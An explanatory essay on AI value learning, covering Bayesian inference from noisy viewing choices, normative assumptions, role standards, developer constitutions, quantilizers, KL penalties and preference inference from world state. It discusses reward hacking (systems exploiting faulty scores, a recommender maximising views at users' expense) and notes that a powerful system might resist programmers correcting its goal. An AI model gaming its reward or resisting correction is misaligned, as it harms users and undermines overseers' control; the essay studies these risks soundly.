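A value learner can treat behaviour as evidence that is sometimes wrong, as a doctor treats a blood test. When a patient tests positive, the doctor considers how often the test is positive in people who have the disease and how often in people who don't.

Suppose 100 viewers each choose at eleven o'clock whether to watch the next episode or go to bed. The same choice is better for all of them, and the learner starts with even odds on which it is. The designer assumes that 80 percent of people watch if watching is better for them, and that 60 percent watch even if going to bed is better, because the next episode starts by itself. The learner then sees 62 watch and 38 go to bed.

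Each person who watches multiplies the odds that bed is better by 0.6/0.8, or 0.75. Each person who goes to bed multiplies them by 0.4/0.2, or 2. If the viewers choose independently, the odds in favour of bed are:

0.75⁶² × 2³⁸ ≈ 4,900

So the learner should favour "bed is better" by about 5,000 to 1, although most people watched. On these assumptions almost anyone might watch, so turning the television off is much stronger evidence for bed than leaving it on is for watching. At least 71 of the 100 people would have to watch before the evidence favoured watching. The noisy-choice formula can't give this answer, because it always ranks the more common of two options first.

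The answer depends entirely on the two assumed percentages:

| Share who watch if watching is better | Share who watch if bed is better | What 62 watchers in 100 favour |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 60% | bed, by about 4,900 to 1 |
| 70% | 60% | bed, by about 4 to 1 |
| 65% | 50% | watching, by about 15 to 1 |
| 60% | 40% | watching, by about 17,000 to 1 |

The designer can't tell from the 62 choices which row to use. In the first row, about 60 percent of people watch if bed is better, and in the last row, about 60 percent watch if watching is better. If she thinks the two rows are equally likely, she learns almost nothing from the 62 choices about which option is better, and she would learn no more if 62,000 people out of 100,000 watched.

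An experiment could supply part of what is missing. If the company turned autoplay off for a random half of its users and only 45 in 100 of them watched, autoplay would account for 17 of the 62. But the experiment wouldn't show whether those 17 people had made a mistake, or whether autoplay had saved them the trouble of finding an episode they were glad to see.

Sometimes everyone agrees on the premise that must be added to behaviour. Sotala describes a test in which a child points at one of two trays of treats and receives the other. Three-year-olds often point at the tray with five treats and get two, even though they understand the rule. Nobody concludes that they prefer two treats, because we assume that children want more.

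*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015) uses such shared assumptions in a program that infers a person's preferences, false beliefs and biases together from their movements around a simple simulated world. The researchers showed the same movements to human volunteers. When a few actions fitted several explanations, the volunteers offered several, and the program could reproduce that range. This is a sensible check on a model of human error, but it shows only that the program shares the volunteers' assumptions. The volunteers might disagree with each other about why someone watches late-night television.

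### Six places to look for a premise

Designers could get the missing premises from at least six sources. Here is what each might contribute in the case of the teacher who stays up on Tuesday after resolving on Sunday to go to bed:

| Source | Premise it might add | Who supplies it |
|---|---|---|
| Stated assumptions | Sunday's plan reflects her values better than Tuesday's choice | the designer or the teacher |
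| Ethical principles | nobody should interfere with her plans without her consent | moral argument |
| Standards for a role | a good assistant reminds her and lets her decide | the people whom the assistant affects |
| Her own answers | what she says in the morning counts | the teacher |
| Idealised preferences | what she would want if she knew more counts | a model of the teacher |
| Written principles | the system should support the habits she would endorse | the developer |

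Her viewing record entails none of these, and each needs a defence of its own.

### Telling the learner what to trust

The most direct method is to tell the learner which behaviour to trust. Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, compare this to training a program with a few labelled examples and many unlabelled ones. In this comparison, the labels are normative assumptions. Some usually go unstated because they are so obvious, for example that a person who is red in the face and shouting insults at you is angry, and that this is not a good thing. Others are people's preferences about their own preferences. Someone may want her moral values to outweigh her tastes, or want a system to ignore her unconscious prejudices.

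Preferences of this second kind are attractive because the person herself decides which of her wants should count. But these preferences can conflict, and can be worse than the wants they govern. For example, a man may wish to be rid of his sympathy for strangers because he thinks it makes him weak.

Gorman and Armstrong think a full list of assumptions would be far too complex to write by hand. They expect programmers to try some, see what the system does and revise them. Until the programmers finish, the system has the wrong goal, and a powerful system might try to stop them from changing that goal further.

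They also simulated a video recommender. Each day it chose one of 1,000 videos for a user and earned a point if the user watched to the end. Five features of each video described things users enjoy, such as genre and storyline, and five described tricks, such as cliffhangers. The chance that a user finished a video was exp(−d² − t²), where d is the distance between the video and the user's tastes, and t is the distance between its tricks and the ones that work on that user. Finishing was worth 10 − 100d² to the user, and doing something else was worth 0.

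Suppose one video has d² = 0.05 and t² = 0.60. The user finishes it 52 percent of the time, and it is worth 5 to her. Another has d² = 0.15 and t² = 0.10. She finishes it 78 percent of the time, but it leaves her worse off by 5. A recommender that maximises completed views will choose the second. The full simulation averaged results over 150 users. When a system with full information about its users maximised completed views, they finished about 77 percent of the videos, and the average value to them was −2.4. When a system always chose the video each user would most enjoy, they finished about 46 percent, and the average value was about +3.

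The result depends on the labels that the programmers chose for this simulation, where they labelled cliffhangers as tricks. The formula for finishing a video treats tastes and tricks the same way, so swapping the two labels would not change the viewing that the model predicts.

Gorman and Armstrong conclude that a system that knows people's biases is more dangerous than one that knows their values, and that a system should learn values directly instead of inferring them from biases and behaviour. The same warning applies to the table of error rates, because a company that knows that 60 percent of people will watch against their own interests can use that knowledge to keep them watching.

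### Principles that say which facts matter

Kim, Donaldson and Hooker use observation to check whether an action meets the condition that an ethical principle sets, as in their case of the stolen watch. They apply the same test to an ambulance driver who uses the siren on every trip, even without an emergency, to arrive sooner. Her plan would fail the test if researchers found that other drivers would ignore a siren that every ambulance used all the time.

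Typical behaviour can matter a great deal to such a test. In some places, drivers push into moving traffic from a side street without waiting for a gap, and other drivers expect it and make room. Elsewhere, the same move would cause accidents. If drivers should do what they can reasonably expect to have the best results, they should drive differently in the two places. What most drivers do matters here because it affects the results, and we can take it into account without assuming that it is right because it is common.

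Their third principle concerns autonomy. Suppose a man starts to cross the road without seeing an oncoming car, and a passer-by pulls him back. Kim, Donaldson and Hooker argue that the passer-by hasn't violated his autonomy, because his plan was to cross only if no cars were coming. This gives a useful test for correcting the teacher. If she plans to stop watching at eleven but her clock is stuck at ten, a system that pauses the episode to tell her the time is helping her carry out her plan. But a system would be overruling her if it locked the television when she knew the time and chose to keep watching.

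Kim, Donaldson and Hooker support the proposal with worked examples in formal logic, which do not show how well a real system would apply it. They also say that the three principles may not be sufficient for right action. In the teacher's case, watching one more episode satisfies two of them, because she could still watch it if everyone who felt like it did the same, and she violates no one's autonomy if she disturbs nobody. The remaining principle, about good results, requires somebody to know what is good for her. The principles therefore help more in deciding what a system may do to her than in deciding whether she should go to bed.

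An alternative is to learn the principles from moral philosophers' judgments about particular cases, as Anderson and Anderson have done. Kim, Donaldson and Hooker object that experts often disagree, and that we couldn't check whether they are reliable without already knowing which principles are correct.

### What a good assistant does

A system could also take its standards from its job. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) accept that a reward learned from people's choices may be adequate for narrow tasks such as buying groceries, where people usually know how to weigh quality against cost. For an assistant that helps someone over a long period, they propose using the ideal of a good assistant as the standard instead of the user's preferences. A good assistant admits when it is unsure what the user wants. It helps her understand the options in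 a hard choice without pretending to know which is best. It lets her values change without manipulating them, and it may refuse to help her harm others.

Such an assistant could remind the teacher of the resolution she made on Sunday as the credits roll, and leave the decision to her. It could do this without determining whether the 62 or the 38 had chosen better. A program that a sleep clinic prescribed for her might reasonably be more insistent, because it has a different purpose.

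Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that chatbot training already works partly in this way. Raters usually judge whether an answer is helpful, harmless or truthful, not whether they want it for themselves, so their choices are evidence about a standard. This affects how designers should weigh those choices. If most users say they would enjoy a model that reproduces copyrighted stories, their answers are evidence of what they enjoy, but copyright holders might still deserve a veto. If most raters fail to notice a kind of insult, it may be better to ask the people it hurts.

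However, a role can itself be bad. A casino host who meets every standard of the job keeps gamblers at the table. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues answer that everyone a system affects should help negotiate its standards. They think this is more realistic than relying on one benevolent developer, because parties who mainly care about themselves can still gain from an agreement. But stronger parties tend to get better terms, so we would still have to ask whether the agreement was fair.

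### Asking her, or imagining her better informed

The teacher can tell the system what she thinks of her late nights, but her answers are fallible too. Suppose 70 percent of people regret watching when bed was better, and 20 percent regret it even when watching was better. Five independent mornings of regret then favour bed by about 525 to 1. But if tired people regret nearly everything, and 60 percent regret watching even when it was better, the same five mornings favour bed by only about 2 to 1.

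Asking people still adds information that their behaviour lacks. Gorman and Armstrong describe an experiment that compared clicks on links with people's ratings. Some users clicked more because they couldn't find what they were looking for, so a system that maximised clicks would have made the site worse for them. The ratings revealed this problem. People can also follow the crowd when they give ratings, but a person can explain her answer, and the system can ask again when she is less tired.

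Designers could go further and ask what the teacher would want if she were better informed. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues consider this a partial solution, because it works only when people's preferences change through learning or reflection. If the teacher discovers that she does well on seven hours' sleep and drops her resolution, her new preference is better informed than her old one. But preferences also change when people take up an art in order to come to appreciate it, or adapt to hardship, as the retired cleaner may have done. Their new preferences are no better informed than their old ones. A system that serves whatever people want at the moment may shift their preferences in undesirable ways.

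A designer can check predictions about how a teacher would respond to learning a little more, though not predictions about a perfectly informed teacher. If the system predicts that the teacher would give up her resolution if she learned how much sleep she needs, it can show her the evidence and check whether she does. This tests the prediction, but not the premise that her better-informed preference is the one that should count.

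### Principles that developers write down

AI companies already put normative premises into training by writing them down. Askell and colleagues write that Anthropic's constitution for Claude "plays a crucial role in our training process". Azar (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution*, reports that its uses include producing synthetic training data and ranking the model's responses. When responses are ranked by how well they fit written principles rather than by which ones people prefer, a response that most people dislike can rank first.

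According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic used to give its models a simpler list of principles, such as choosing the least racist or sexist response. A few absolute prohibitions remain, including one on helping with biological weapons.

OpenAI has a comparable document, the Model Spec, which its *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the company's "formal framework for model behavior". OpenAI has revised it repeatedly, partly in response to outside feedback, according to its *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025). OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* summarise the August 2026 changes, which clarified how models should relate to teenagers and handle false premises.

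Publication lets people challenge these premises, but the companies decide which feedback to accept. The documents also describe only how the companies want their models to behave, so testing is needed to show whether the models behave that way. A model still needs facts about its users to apply the principles.

### Ordinary actions as a safe default

A system may have to act before anyone has settled these questions. In that case, it can use typical behaviour as a guide to what is safe rather than what is good.

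Suppose an assistant must get the teacher to bed by eleven, and it scores each possible action by how soon she falls asleep. A system that maximised this score might cut off the electricity or drug her tea, which human assistants almost never do. *New paper* (2015), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes a method by its researcher Jessica Taylor that uses this fact. A *quantilizer* starts from a distribution of actions, such as those a human assistant might take, weighted by how likely each is. It ranks them by score and picks at random from the best fraction, q. If q is 0.1, it picks from the top 10 percent.

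A quantilizer can't choose any action more than 1/q times as often as the people it is based on. Its expected harm is therefore at most 1/q times theirs:

expected harm of the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × expected harm of ordinary behaviour

Suppose one ordinary action in 10,000 causes 1,000 units of harm, and the rest cause none. Ordinary behaviour has an expected harm of 0.1 units. A quantilizer that samples from the top 10 percent of ordinary actions has an expected harm of at most 1 unit, and one that samples from the top 1 percent has at most 10. A maximiser that found the harmful action and scored it highest would cause 1,000 units of harm every time.

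The guarantee holds even if the designer doesn't know which actions are harmful, as long as people rarely take them. The reasoning in *When to use quantilization* is that a teacher may forget to list some failures in the instructions, but she shouldn't leave out the ones she often commits herself.

The guarantee is only relative to what people do. If human assistants lie to their clients 5 percent of the time and lying earns a high score, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 could lie half the time. It would be much less honest than the average person, even though it chose only ordinary actions.

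In *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?*, Carey (2019) examines when quantilization is the best choice. He divides what the designer wants into a part she has written down and a hidden part. If the hidden part can make an action much worse than it looks but not much better, quantilizing gives the best guarantee. If hidden losses are limited but hidden gains are not, either maximising or plain imitation gives a better guarantee. If both are unlimited, only exact imitation gives any guarantee. *When to use quantilization* puts fully general, independent tasks in this last group, because their actions can have enormous effects, good or bad.

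Carey tested quantilizers on three computer tasks with faulty scores. In one, a simulated hopping robot was scored on leaning forward, when the real aim was to stay up and move along. The maximisers exploited the faulty score in all three tasks, and the quantilizers outperformed them. But only one quantilizer, in the hopping task, clearly beat plain imitation. In the other two tasks, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation, even in the pinball game, the only task where the theory's guarantee applied.

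Repeated decisions weaken the protection, and MIRI notes that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. Suppose people take a certain step one time in ten. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 could take it every time, so it could always complete a sequence of six such steps that people would complete once in a million attempts.

### Staying close to an imitation

The penalty that keeps a chatbot near its starting probabilities relies on typical behaviour in a similar way. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) point out in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that the starting model only imitates people, so a model that stays close to it may still behave very differently from them.

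The gap matters most in new situations. An imitator can't predict with certainty what people would do in a situation it has never seen, so it has to give some probability to actions they would never take. The usual penalty is the logarithm of the ratio between the trained model's probability for an action and the imitator's. If the imitator gives an action a probability of 1 in 1,000, the penalty for taking it with certainty is ln 1,000, or about 6.9. At one in a billion, the penalty is still only about 20.7. If the action earns enough reward to outweigh the penalty, training will still favour it.

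More data helps little. Cohen and colleagues prove that for an ideal imitator, the safe limit on the penalty grows extremely slowly with training, because simple, unprecedented events keep occurring. In an experiment with the language model Mixtral, further training exploited the imitator's tendency not to rule out simple behaviour. Cohen and colleagues call the result bad but not catastrophic. They would prefer an imitator that asks for help when it is unsure, though nobody can yet run the ideal version.

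*MONA* (2025) adds that distance from the starting model doesn't measure danger. A damaging lie in familiar language could count as a smaller departure than a harmless change of style. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that recent work sometimes leaves out the penalty on this distance.

### What an unbroken vase shows

A system can also learn what to leave alone from the state of a place where people live. In *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019) imagine that Alice asks a household robot to go to a door but forgets to tell it not to break the vase on the way. Alice has been walking around the room for some time and the vase is still intact, so she has probably been taking care not to break it.

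The robot considers different reward functions, simulates how Alice would have behaved under each, and favours those that make the present state of the room likely. Suppose she has passed the vase 20 times, and a person who didn't care about it would break it on one pass in ten. The vase would survive all 20 passes about 12 percent of the time if she didn't care about it, and almost always if she did. An unbroken vase is therefore about 8 times as likely if she cares. Jeon and colleagues illustrate the same idea with a robot that sees a spotless carpet beside a paved path and can infer that people have avoided stepping on the carpet.

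Shah and colleagues tested an algorithm of this kind in five small simulated settings. In four, the robot did what Alice wanted, including picking apples after it saw some in a basket and keeping a toy train supplied with batteries. In the fifth, the vase was far from any route Alice would have taken, so it would have been intact whether or not she cared about it, and the robot walked through it. When the robot did not know where Alice had started, it considered routes that would have taken her past the vase, and it avoided breaking the vase.

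The method was better at learning what to avoid than what to do. When the robot assumed that Alice had been acting for longer than she had, it still learned not to break things, but it inferred that she didn't care much about apples because she had picked only two in all that time. This supports using the present state as a reason for caution rather than a source of new goals.

The method has no general guarantee, and the tests relied on a known model of how the world works and on features the researchers chose by hand. The method also assumes that people produced the state they wanted. Shah and colleagues give the example of oxygen in the air, which we need but did not put there, so the algorithm wouldn't infer that we want it. It could also make the opposite mistake, inferring that a hospital's cleaners wanted their five o'clock shifts because those shifts are long-standing.

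The teacher set her alarm for half past six, so a system has good reason not to switch it off. Autoplay is also on, but Netflix turned it on, so the system would be wrong to conclude that she wants the next episode to start. It would still be wise to ask her before changing the setting.
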